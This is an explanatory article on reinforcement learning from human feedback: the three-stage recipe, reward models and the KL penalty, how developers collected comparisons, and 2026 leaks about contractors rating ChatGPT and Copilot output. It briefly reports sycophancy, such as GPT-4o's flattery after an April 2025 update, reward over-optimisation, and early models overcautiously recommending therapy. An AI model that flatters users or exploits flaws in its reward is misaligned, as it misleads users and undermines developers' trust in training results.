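# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how it is done, what it does to models, and how much the public sees

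## How human comparisons are used to train a chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI model using people's judgements of which of its answers is better. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the text-producing systems inside chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare the language model's answers. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the language model so that it writes answers the second model scores more highly. RLHF is one part of post-training, which is everything a developer does to a language model after its long initial training on web text.

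### What a pretrained language model does

In that first phase, called pretraining, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. If the text is a question, the continuation may be an answer or anything else that tends to follow a question on a web page.

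The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models completed an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave the name and the dates in office, then stopped.

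A base model sometimes continues a prompt instead of answering it. In an example from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a user typed "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." The base model GPT-3 wrote more requests of the same kind, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a reasonable prediction, since a line like that could well come from a list of exercises. Fortune (2022) used nearly the same prompt to explain why OpenAI's paying customers found GPT-3 hard to steer.

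In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue that making a language model bigger does not in itself make it follow a user's instructions helpfully and safely, because it is trained for a different goal, predicting the next token on a web page. They introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, and its three training stages became the standard recipe.

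### One prompt through the three stages

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, a labeller (a person who writes, compares or rates answers for training) writes a good reply to the moon-landing request. The developer trains the base model to imitate that reply and many others; InstructGPT's training set had about 13,000 prompts. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but every text is now a request followed by a helpful response. Afterwards, the model answers the moon-landing request instead of adding to the list.

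In the second stage, labellers compare answers written by the fine-tuned model. Suppose it writes two. One tells the child that astronauts flew to the Moon in a rocket, walked about in big white suits and brought home some rocks. The other gives the date, the names of the spacecraft's modules and the thrust of the rocket's engines. Both are accurate, but a labeller picks the first. The prompt, the two answers and the choice make up one comparison, and a large collection of comparisons is called preference data.

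The developer uses the preference data to train a reward model. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number instead of text. Training raises the number for answers that labellers chose and lowers it for answers they rejected. The simple account of the Moon might score 1.4 and the technical one 0.2. Only the gap between the scores is meaningful, and it represents how likely a labeller would be to choose the first answer over the second.

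The third stage is reinforcement learning. The language model being trained is now called the policy, because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer. The developer gives it a prompt, it writes an answer, and the reward model scores that answer. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. After many rounds, the policy will tend to answer a request to explain volcanoes to a child in the plain style that won the comparison about the Moon, even if no labeller saw a question about volcanoes.

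No person reads the answers in this last stage, for which Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts without human labels. Human judgement reaches the policy only through the reward model, so the policy is also trained on the reward model's mistakes. Developers can repeat the process by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and training a new reward model, though most of InstructGPT's comparisons were of answers from models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

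### Why people compare answers

Lambert describes RLHF as a method for problems that are hard to specify. A programmer can write down what it means to win at chess, but nobody has a formula for a good explanation to a six-year-old. Lambert's example is a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. Another acknowledges the stress and suggests one quick run-through, then rest. Most readers could say at once which reply they would rather receive, though both give much the same advice. Writing a rule that captures that preference and also works for tax questions and love poems would be far harder.

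Labellers could instead write ideal answers, as they do in the first stage, or give each answer a mark. But writing an answer takes longer than choosing between two, and people can often recognise a better answer even when they couldn't write it. Marks are hard to compare across labellers, because one may give six out of seven to an answer that another would give four, while choosing between two answers doesn't require a shared scale.

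Comparisons also carry information that examples lack. Lambert points out that supervised fine-tuning trains a model token by token towards one response. A comparison covers whole responses and includes a rejected answer as well as a chosen one, so the model gets a signal about what to avoid.

The reward model learns the preferences of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues say explicitly that their procedure fits GPT-3 to the stated preferences of their labellers and researchers, not to any broader notion of human values.

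### Why the policy stays near a reference model

The developer can't rely on rising scores alone to decide how long to run the third stage, because the reward model only estimates the quality of an answer. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labellers whose choices weren't used in training, the models predicted about 70% of those choices. The reward models were also trained on only certain kinds of answer, mostly ones written by the fine-tuned model. A policy that produces very different answers can get high scores for answers that don't deserve them. Pushing a learned reward so far that true quality levels off or falls is called over-optimisation.

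Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before the reinforcement learning, called the reference model, and penalize the policy for departing from it. The KL penalty (named after Kullback and Leibler, who devised the underlying measure of distance) reduces the reward when the policy gives an answer a much higher probability than the reference model does. A setting called β controls the strength of the penalty. A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it began but leaves it less room to raise its score.

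A second reason to keep the model close to its starting point is that careless training can damage what it has already learned. Most reinforcement learning starts from a system that can do nothing, but a language model already has a great deal of knowledge and skill. InstructGPT's scores fell on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary next-token prediction back into the third stage.

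### A short history, 2017 to 2022

RLHF was used on other tasks before chatbots. Its main early reference is a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, who trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari video games. People watched pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour and picked the better one. A reward predictor learned from their choices, and the system learned to maximise the predicted reward. Work on language models followed in 2019. By Lambert's account, much of the present vocabulary, including "reward model" and "KL distance", took shape that year. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summarising text. InstructGPT adopted their procedure almost unchanged and extended it from summarising to the tasks OpenAI's customers requested.

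In tests reported in early 2022, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included some worked examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for part of the gain and reinforcement learning added more. The labellers were OpenAI's own contractors, whose preferences the model had been trained to satisfy, but a second group who had supplied no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, OpenAI said it had used the same methods with slightly different data: trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies.

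### Other training signals, and the mixture in 2026

In 2022 RLHF was the centre of post-training. Developers have since added several other methods, some of which replace part of the pipeline and others the human judge.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model. It trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. DPO is much simpler to run and spread quickly among groups that publish their models. But Lambert judges that full reinforcement learning continues to perform better, for reasons researchers do not understand well.

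With AI feedback, a model compares or scores the answers in place of a person. Rubrics are written criteria for scoring an answer. For the moon-landing prompt, they might require the answer to get the facts right, stay within a few sentences and use only words a six-year-old would know. A language model checks each criterion, and the developer combines the results into one reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this method has the drawback of depending strongly on the quality of the model that does the checking.

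Verifiable rewards come from an automatic check, such as a unit test for code or a known correct answer to a sum. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares them with reward models built on preferences, which apply almost anywhere but need human or other preference data and can be opaque. Verifiable rewards are reliable, but they only work where a computer can check the outcome, which rules out questions such as whether a child would follow an explanation.

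So developers combine them, and the recipes Lambert collects show the balance shifting. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million example answers, then about a million preference pairs, then about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, used large-scale training on verifiable rewards near the start and added preference reward models in a final mixed stage. By 2026 several developers were training specialist models for different skills, then training a single model to reproduce what they do. Kimi K3 drew on nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 on more than ten.

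Developers also combine several kinds of reward. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on another Chinese model, describes a combination of fixed rules, models that output a score and models that write out a judgement, with answers by human experts as a guide to style. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers. OpenAI adds that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

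Human comparisons are still part of training. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (the safety and testing document that accompanies a new model), Anthropic states that it engages workers for "preference selection". The card does not give the weight of their choices relative to other signals. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained a model to write rubrics for judging long research reports. Adding format checks and an AI quality score to the human-preference reward improved the match with people's choices by less than one percentage point, and the paper attributes most of the match to the human preferences. This experiment covered only one task, and human preference was also the measure of success. Verifiable rewards probably matter far more in mathematics and coding. Lambert seems about right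 that preference training mainly governs style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, while verifiable rewards raise performance where answers can be checked.

### The kinds of evidence about RLHF

Evidence on how developers carry out this training and how it affects models comes from seven kinds of source, each with a characteristic weakness.

- Developers' documents are first-hand, but companies choose what goes into them, and the fullest descriptions tend to concern older models.
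- Leaks and testimony from workers reach matters that companies leave out. They are fragments, often from one project at one date, and outsiders can seldom check them.
- Mathematical results are certain given their assumptions, among them assumptions about how people choose, which real labellers may not satisfy.
- Studies of labellers measure human choices directly, though usually among participants and datasets open to researchers, who may differ from a company's own workforce.
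- Controlled experiments can isolate a cause. To afford this, researchers often use models much smaller than commercial ones, and sometimes a model in place of the human judge.
- Deployed chatbots show effects on real users, but developers change many things at once. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 combined a new reward from users' ratings with changes to memory and fresher data, and the company could say only that each may have contributed to the flattery that followed.
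- Disclosure records and surveys capture what companies state and what members of the public say they know or believe, which can both be some way from what happens in training.

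## What developers have published about collecting comparisons

Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook, that how to collect comparisons well is among the most opaque parts of public knowledge about RLHF. The fullest accounts are several years old. Ouyang and colleagues described OpenAI's procedure for InstructGPT in March 2022. A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described the one behind Anthropic's early work on Claude. Meta described its own in *Llama 2* (2023) and, more briefly, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). More recently, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explained how the chip company NVIDIA made a large dataset that it has released.

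### Where the prompts come from

A developer can take prompts from real users or ask labellers to write them, and OpenAI did both for InstructGPT. Customers wrote 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts in the reward model's training set, and labellers wrote the other 6,623. The customers were trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT on a web page called the Playground, where OpenAI repeatedly notified them that it might train on what they typed. OpenAI removed near-duplicates, capped each user at 200 prompts and screened for personal information. It needed the labellers' prompts to get started, because people using plain GPT-3 seldom phrased their requests as instructions.

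Anthropic and Meta had labellers write the prompts. Meta asked for fairly simple ones at first and harder ones later. Anthropic's workers could raise any topic, though the researchers gave them suggestions. One suggestion was to ask the model why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta, and see whether it objected.

Customers' prompts are closer to real use, but they cover only what those customers wanted. Nearly half of InstructGPT's customer prompts asked the model to generate a piece of text, such as a story, and over 96% were in English.

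### Showing and grading the answers

OpenAI showed a labeller between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. These pairs overlap heavily. When OpenAI shuffled them all together as if they were separate judgements, the reward model overfitted, meaning it learned the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. OpenAI fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

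Anthropic and Meta showed raters two answers at a time. Meta did this mainly because it allowed a greater variety of prompts. To make the two answers differ, Meta took them from two variants of its model and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is.

Labellers can also rate each answer separately. Lambert reports that developers commonly train on rankings and keep ratings as extra information. OpenAI's labellers scored each answer from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for problems such as invented facts or harmful advice, and then ranked the whole set.

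When labellers see only two answers, they usually record how much better the preferred one is. Developers have differed in the scales they used for this and in how they handled answers that labellers found about equal.

| Source | What the labeller records | Equal or nearly equal answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert's five-point example | A much better, A better, tie, B better, B much better | The labeller can record a tie |
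| Ouyang and colleagues | A ranking of four to nine answers | OpenAI encouraged ties, then dropped them from training |
| Bai and colleagues | Eight points, from A much better to B much better | No tie option; Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences |
| *Llama 2* | A choice, then one of four strengths | No tie option; Meta kept weak preferences |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | A choice, then one of four strengths | No tie option; Meta dropped the two weakest levels |
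| Wang and colleagues | Six points, or "neither response is valid" | No tie option; NVIDIA did not train on pairs whose average rounded to zero |

A rating scale with an even number of points forces labellers to prefer one answer, even if only weakly. These weak preferences are hard to learn from. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted about 81% of labellers' choices when they had called one answer "significantly better", but only 55% when they had called it "negligibly better" or were unsure, which is close to chance. Dropping such pairs removes a lot of noise, but also the evidence that people found two answers equally good, so the reward model may learn to score answers differently when labellers would rate them the same.

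How strongly labellers prefer one answer to another has mattered less than one might expect. Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences and gave the remaining comparisons equal weight. Meta trained its reward model to score two answers further apart when labellers strongly preferred one. In a test on helpfulness data, this raised average accuracy from 62.5% to about 63%.

The interface may affect people's choices, but Lambert says researchers have not studied this well. For example, users can think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too fast. Companies also collect judgements inside their products. ChatGPT has shown some users two answers side by side, though the pair Lambert received were so similar in content that a choice between them would have revealed little. Many chatbots also have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Some companies train on these judgements, and others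 use them only to evaluate models.

### Conversations, and who should judge them

A labeller can compare answers at every turn of a conversation. Anthropic's workers did this, and the conversation continued from whichever answer they picked. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. For Llama 3, Meta split each conversation into separate examples, one per turn, and treated everything said earlier as part of the prompt.

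NVIDIA started from conversations that people had already had with chatbots. To avoid using text written by ChatGPT, it had other models rewrite the assistant's earlier turns, then asked labellers to judge only the last answer. This can produce odd conversations, since the user's next message was a reply to the original answer. Wang and colleagues looked through about a hundred conversations and found the problem rare.

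When people compare answers in live conversation, the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. Inspired by John Schulman, one of InstructGPT's authors, Lambert asks whether these should be different people. Someone who states an opinion in a prompt may prefer the answer that agrees with it, and so teach the model sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. A stranger has less reason to want agreement but may misread the request. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, since their labellers had to infer what OpenAI's customers meant. Splitting the roles also makes long conversations impractical, because the writer can't continue until somebody else has chosen an answer. Lambert leaves the question open, and none of the developers' accounts above reports a test of it.

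### InstructGPT's screened contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and OpenAI compared their decisions with its researchers'. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers marked the replies out of seven. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement with the researchers and a six for the replies. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about.

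A test like this favours people who already agree with the researchers, so the reward model is trained on a narrower range of preferences. The labellers it selected still differed in background from OpenAI's staff. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

The contractors had written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. According to the published excerpt, answers should be helpful, truthful and harmless. For example, an answer should not assume that "football" means American football. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise. In borderline cases, contractors should ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

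That excerpt comes from the instructions for the final evaluation of the models, in which OpenAI told labellers that truth and harmlessness matter more than helpfulness in most tasks. But when the same team labelled InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first. Ouyang and colleagues explain that putting truth and harmlessness first would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse a request, which they left to later work.

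### Anthropic's live conversations

Anthropic relied much less on screening and instructions. It invited American workers on Amazon's task marketplace, Mechanical Turk, to chat with its models, and found that about 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers judged these workers by the quality and variety of their writing, reasoning that people who hold interesting conversations would also judge answers well. They did not filter workers by whether their choices matched anyone else's. Those who passed joined others hired on Upwork in a group of about 30, who received the most important tasks and talked to the researchers daily on Slack. Anthropic says it tried to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage.

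The workers mostly decided for themselves what counted as helpful. The main exception was honesty. Their instructions said that lying isn't helpful, and that they should never reward an answer such as an exact air fare the model had no way of knowing. Workers still often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work, even though they could have checked an address by clicking on it.

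Anthropic collected harmlessness data separately. Workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and, at each turn, picked the more harmful of two answers. In training, the other answer counted as the better one. Picking the more harmful answer let workers push the model as far as they could towards bad behaviour, which suited the company's research on harmful behaviour but produced poor training data. After the first turn, the data rarely included a thoughtful reply to a harmful request, so the model learned what to avoid but little about what to do instead. Some early models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly corrected this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they advise having workers choose the better answer.

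Anthropic collected the comparisons in three stages. The first used a model that had not been through RLHF and produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. In the second, the model usually drafted 16 answers at a time and an early reward model selected the best, which added 52,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmlessness. In the third, Anthropic retrained its models roughly once a week for about five weeks and gave each new version to the workers. This added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and brought the total for both categories to about 162,000.

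*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' alignment documents, notes that Anthropic trained its reward models on comparisons made from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before training them on workers' choices. Votes from those communities were used as the sign of preference, so part of the human feedback came from people who did not know they were supplying it.

### Llama 2's weekly batches

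Meta worked on a much larger scale, collecting 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches from labellers supplied by outside vendors. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, as Meta took on more labellers and they became faster. Nearly half the total came in the last three batches. Meta then added about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, over a million of them from StackExchange.

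The company had planned to rely more on example answers written by people. It checked 180 of them, found that the model's own answers were often as good, and stopped collecting human-written ones at 27,540. It put the effort into comparisons instead.

Like Anthropic, Meta collected helpfulness and safety data separately, and it trained a reward model for each. Safety labellers also recorded whether each answer was safe. Meta left out any comparison in which the labeller preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed that people would prefer safer answers. This rule may be sensible for a safety dataset, but it means Meta filtered the resulting "human preferences" according to its own view of what people prefer.

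As Llama 2 improved, labellers found its answers harder to tell apart. Over 14 weeks, the share of comparisons marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose dramatically, and the share marked "significantly better" fell. Meta ran six rounds of training for Llama 3 and discarded comparisons with weak preferences. If the trend from Llama 2 continued, Meta would have had to discard a growing share of the comparisons it paid for. Meta also added a step in which labellers improved the answer they had chosen, by editing it or telling the model what to change. Some prompts therefore had three ranked answers, with the edited one on top.

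### HelpSteer3 and other recent accounts

HelpSteer3-Preference is the most detailed recent example. It contains 40,476 pairs of answers, far fewer than Llama 2's dataset, but NVIDIA had three to five people judge each pair. More than 6,400 labellers in 77 countries and regions took part. Those judging science and mathematics needed a relevant degree, and those judging code needed experience as software engineers. Labellers could use a search engine to check facts but not a language model, and they wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice.

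NVIDIA then filtered the results heavily. It removed any pair that even one labeller had marked as having no valid answer. For each remaining pair, it kept the three judgements closest to one another. It dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them. Wang and colleagues reason that wide disagreement means a task was too subjective or that somebody missed something important. This filtering partly explains the dataset's very high agreement between labellers. It also tends to remove disagreement on questions where reasonable people differ.

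The vendor may also affect the judgements. Scale AI's labellers, who handled general, scientific and coding prompts, gave judgements that clustered around "better", while those from Translated, who handled 13 languages other than English, gave judgements that clustered around the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train people to give firmer judgements, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, so that the answers differed less. Meta reported a similar effect with example answers, where data from different vendors led to markedly different models.

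Other researchers have tried to use less human labour. *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into collecting prompts, generating answers, filtering them and only then asking people to choose.

Recent documents about leading models, such as Anthropic's September 2026 system card and the GLM-5 report, say much less about human comparisons. Lambert wrote in 2026 that no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In *Lecture 8*, from a course based on the textbook, he says only that very few have, and names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples.

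### Buying comparisons from a vendor

Most of these accounts begin once the labellers are at work. Lambert also describes buying human data, which he did while at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets.

The buyer first has to find a vendor willing to take the job. Vendors can organise only so many skilled people, and they favour large budgets and well-known names, so a new customer may have to wait. Some vendors discount the first batches to win a customer. The two sides then sign a contract and agree on instructions, often a long document that sets out priorities and covers awkward cases. Buyers must book weeks ahead for work in high-demand areas such as mathematics and coding.

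In Lambert's example, a small contract costs about $500,000 and provides weekly deliveries of data for six weeks. The buyer uses the early weeks to find misunderstandings in the data and revise the instructions, and expects to discard a larger share of these batches than of later ones because of poor quality. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

A developer buying comparisons needs to have its training and testing systems ready before the first delivery. If it is still building them, it can't tell the vendor what to fix in time, and it may spend the last weeks paying people to compare answers from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that were never used in a final model, and calls this "just the cost of doing business".

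Lambert also reports that vendors repeatedly failed to deliver what they had agreed to until customers threatened legal or financial action, and that some advertised clients they had never worked with. This is one buyer's account and would be hard to check, but it suggests that collecting the data was messier than published datasets make it appear.

### Why comparisons go stale

A delay of a few months can make comparisons much less useful, because they concern answers that the model no longer gives. Suppose labellers have taught a model to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old without listing engine thrusts. More comparisons between simple and technical explanations would now teach it very little. The developer needs to know which of two simple explanations is better, and the old comparisons don't show that.

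Meta warns that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly as the chatbot's answers change, because the reward model learned from an earlier version's answers. Meta therefore collected new comparisons from the latest version before each round of training. Bai and colleagues found their reward models less reliable on answers with very high scores, which they attribute to a shortage of such answers in the data. Their weekly retraining was meant to make up for this shortage. The new comparisons were also harder to predict, with their final reward model matching 74% of workers' choices on test data from the first stage and 67% on test data from the last.

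Developers call comparisons on-policy when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one. By this standard, public datasets are off-policy for most users, even when new. NVIDIA took HelpSteer3's answers from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, so a developer training a different model can't be sure that the comparisons will apply to that model's answers.

Old data can still be useful. Meta saw no harm from mixing public datasets into Llama 2's reward-model training and kept them in case they helped the model handle unfamiliar answers. For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model on all its available comparisons but mostly used the latest batches for direct preference optimisation (DPO). This seems reasonable, because a reward model can learn general lessons from old examples, while DPO works better on answers like those the chatbot currently writes.

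### What the documents leave out

Developers rarely publish their labelling instructions. OpenAI published its full final instructions for InstructGPT in 2022, but the document was later deleted, and Lambert now hosts a recovered copy. Vendors' contracts also often forbid buyers to release the data. Without both the instructions and the labellers' choices, outsiders can't check whether labellers followed the instructions, or whether the instructions had the intended effect on the finished model. OpenAI publishes rules for model behaviour, but these describe the intended result and not the data used to produce it.

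Outsiders also don't know the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models, according to Lambert. A dataset of "preferences" may contain no human choices. GPT-4 judged the answers in two popular public datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar. Developers can also make pairs without a judge. For example, a developer can ask a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, ask again without that condition, and record the first poem as the winner.

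Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data, although they had the strongest models available to do it instead. Human judgement evidently still has some value to these companies, but the hiring alone doesn't show how much of the specialists' work is comparing responses. Lambert says that much of the human work has moved to writing prompts and to tasks at the limit of what models can do, so a company could employ thousands of experts and still get most of its comparisons from a model.

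## What leaks, reporters and workers reveal about labelling

Developers disclose little in their recent documents about the people who judge answers, so much of what outsiders know about this work in 2026 comes from leaks. That September, the technology news site 404 Media published three articles about contractors who judge the output of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. They draw on internal documents and on workers who spoke anonymously because they weren't permitted to talk to the press. A union-backed survey and reporting on Google's raters add evidence on pay and time pressure.

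### Project Lily, step by step

In a programme known inside OpenAI as Project Lily, hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and judge possible replies. For *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) saw instruction guides, Slack channels, real prompts and the rating system, and spoke to a person who works with the prompts. To protect sources, Cox doesn't quote any of the prompts.

A contractor chooses a task from a dashboard and reads a user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation. The dashboard leaves out the username, but it sometimes shows a summary of what the user has asked ChatGPT to do before and where they may live. The contractor summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT replies.

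Miranda (2026), in *Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas* on the Spanish-language technology site Hipertextual, reports that contractors judge four replies to each prompt. They mark at least three passages in each reply, explain what is good or bad about them, and score the reply from 1 (unusable) to 7 (hardly any room for improvement). Miranda was summarising 404 Media's investigation, so the article doesn't independently confirm it.

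If a user asks for an explanation of the Moon landing for a six-year-old, a contractor might write that the user wants a few simple sentences to read to a child. In one reply, they might mark the description of the astronauts' big white suits as good and a row of rocket emojis as bad, then give the reply a 5. If the four replies score 6, 5, 5 and 2, a developer could turn the scores into five comparisons, because four replies make six pairs and one pair is tied. InstructGPT's labellers also used a seven-point scale, and they ranked the replies as well.

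The marked passages give information that a score leaves out. A reply might get a 3 because it misses the point or because its first sentence is condescending, and a developer would want to fix these problems differently.

Project Lily also has different people write the prompts and judge the replies, which Lambert discusses as a possible protection against sycophancy. But contractors may misread a request that someone else wrote. Asking them to summarise it first probably helps, because anyone checking the work can see whether a low score came from a bad reply or a misunderstanding.

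### What the guides reward and penalise

One guide says an excellent reply shows an understanding of what the user wants, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which also relays 404 Media's findings, lists some of the faults contractors look for, including sycophancy, condescending language, emojis and too much "AI-speak". Miranda reports that one guide gives excessive emojis that don't suit the context as an example of a typical fault.

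The guides also forbid ChatGPT from claiming to have human experiences. It may write that it found some information, but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like". Contractors need some judgement to apply this rule because they are also supposed to reward warmth. If a user writes that their dog has died, the guide tells contractors to mark down a reply that claims to know the feeling, even though many people would like it.

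So a Lily score reflects both what the contractor likes and how well the reply follows OpenAI's rules, as the contractor understands them. This may help when people's first reactions would train a model badly, as with flattery. But it means that the resulting "human preferences" depend heavily on whoever writes the guides.

One reviewer, who called the job "very rote", said the instructions change constantly and often contradict one another. If OpenAI tightened its rule on emojis in June, for example, the same reply could get a 6 in May and a 4 in July. A reward model trained on scores from both months would learn a blend of the two rules unless OpenAI discarded or relabelled the older scores.

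Accuracy seems to count for less in the scores than the guide's wording suggests. According to Tech Times UK, Project Lily doesn't grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, which suggests that other teams do. A fluent reply with a subtle error could therefore score well. This would matter less if OpenAI combines these scores with a separate reward for correctness, which it listed among its training signals in 2025.

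The leaks don't show whether or how scores from the dashboard change the model. Cox describes the contractors as training ChatGPT, while Tech Times UK calls the programme an evaluation process. OpenAI could use the scores to train a reward model, and only that use would be RLHF in the strict sense. It could also use them to choose between two versions of ChatGPT before a release, or to find faults that it then corrects in some other way.

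OpenAI told 404 Media that it passes conversations through a model called Privacy Filter, which removes personal information before contractors see them. It acknowledges that the filter makes mistakes, and a guide tells contractors to escalate any task that contains personal information or raises safety concerns. Other companies also have people read real conversations. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed using human review for users who opt in through a setting, and that Anthropic says it removes account identifiers first. Meta told Fortune (2025) that contractors help improve its training data and that it limits the personal information they see, though it lets them see some on projects about personalisation.

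### Gut reactions to Copilot's image edits

Microsoft's contractors do something closer to the classic comparison of two outputs. *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026) describes at least hundreds of contractors who judge how well Copilot edits pictures. In the typical assignment, according to TechSpot's *Report finds that Microsoft Copilot's human reviewers can see users' uploaded photos*, the contractor sees the user's prompt, the original image and two edits, and decides which edit is better. Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026), relaying 404 Media's reporting, says contractors consider whether the edit follows the instructions, whether it leaves the rest of the picture alone, whether it has visible flaws, and how good it is overall.

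OpenAI wants a written critique of each reply, but Microsoft wants a first impression. "Your gut reaction as a human viewer matters," its instructions say, adding that intuition is good at catching differences in quality that are hard to put into words, which is the usual argument for collecting comparisons. A first impression probably works well for catching a hand with six fingers, but it could easily miss a small change in the background, which contractors are also meant to penalise.

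Many of the Copilot requests that contractors review for Microsoft are sexual, and some involve photographs of real people who may not have consented. Contractors also reported prompts promoting anorexia, and one that seemed designed to produce a suggestive image of young girls. Microsoft pays them to judge how well Copilot carried out each request, not to flag this material. One contractor complained on the internal message board about having to decide which model had produced the appropriate bust size.

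A choice between two edits can't alone show that Copilot should have refused both. If Microsoft trains on these choices, it rewards the model for doing such edits well and would need other data to teach refusal. OpenAI similarly separated doing a task well from refusing it when it collected InstructGPT's training data. Microsoft told 404 Media that it uses customer data as its terms of use describe, including to improve products and enforce its code of conduct.

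### When contractors ask an AI

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) appeared a week after the Project Lily article and covers a wider group of OpenAI projects. According to an internal document, these can include more than ten thousand contractors. All three contractors Cox spoke to said the rules forbid using AI for the work, and two said people had lost their jobs for it. One of the three said it happens "all the time" and is about the only thing that gets a contractor removed at once.

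Another admitted using AI for "a little boost" and shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the three worked for Mercor, a company that recruits contractors to train AI models. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

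The effect on the data depends on which parts of the task the contractor gives to a chatbot. If a chatbot writes the critique, OpenAI pays for a human explanation and gets an AI's. If OpenAI then trains a model on that text, it risks what researchers call model collapse, in which models get worse as they learn from AI-generated writing. If the chatbot also picks the score, OpenAI records AI feedback as human judgement. AI feedback is a respectable training method, but a developer who uses it on purpose can choose and test the model that gives the scores, and decide how much weight to give them. Here OpenAI wouldn't know which scores came from a chatbot, or which chatbot produced them.

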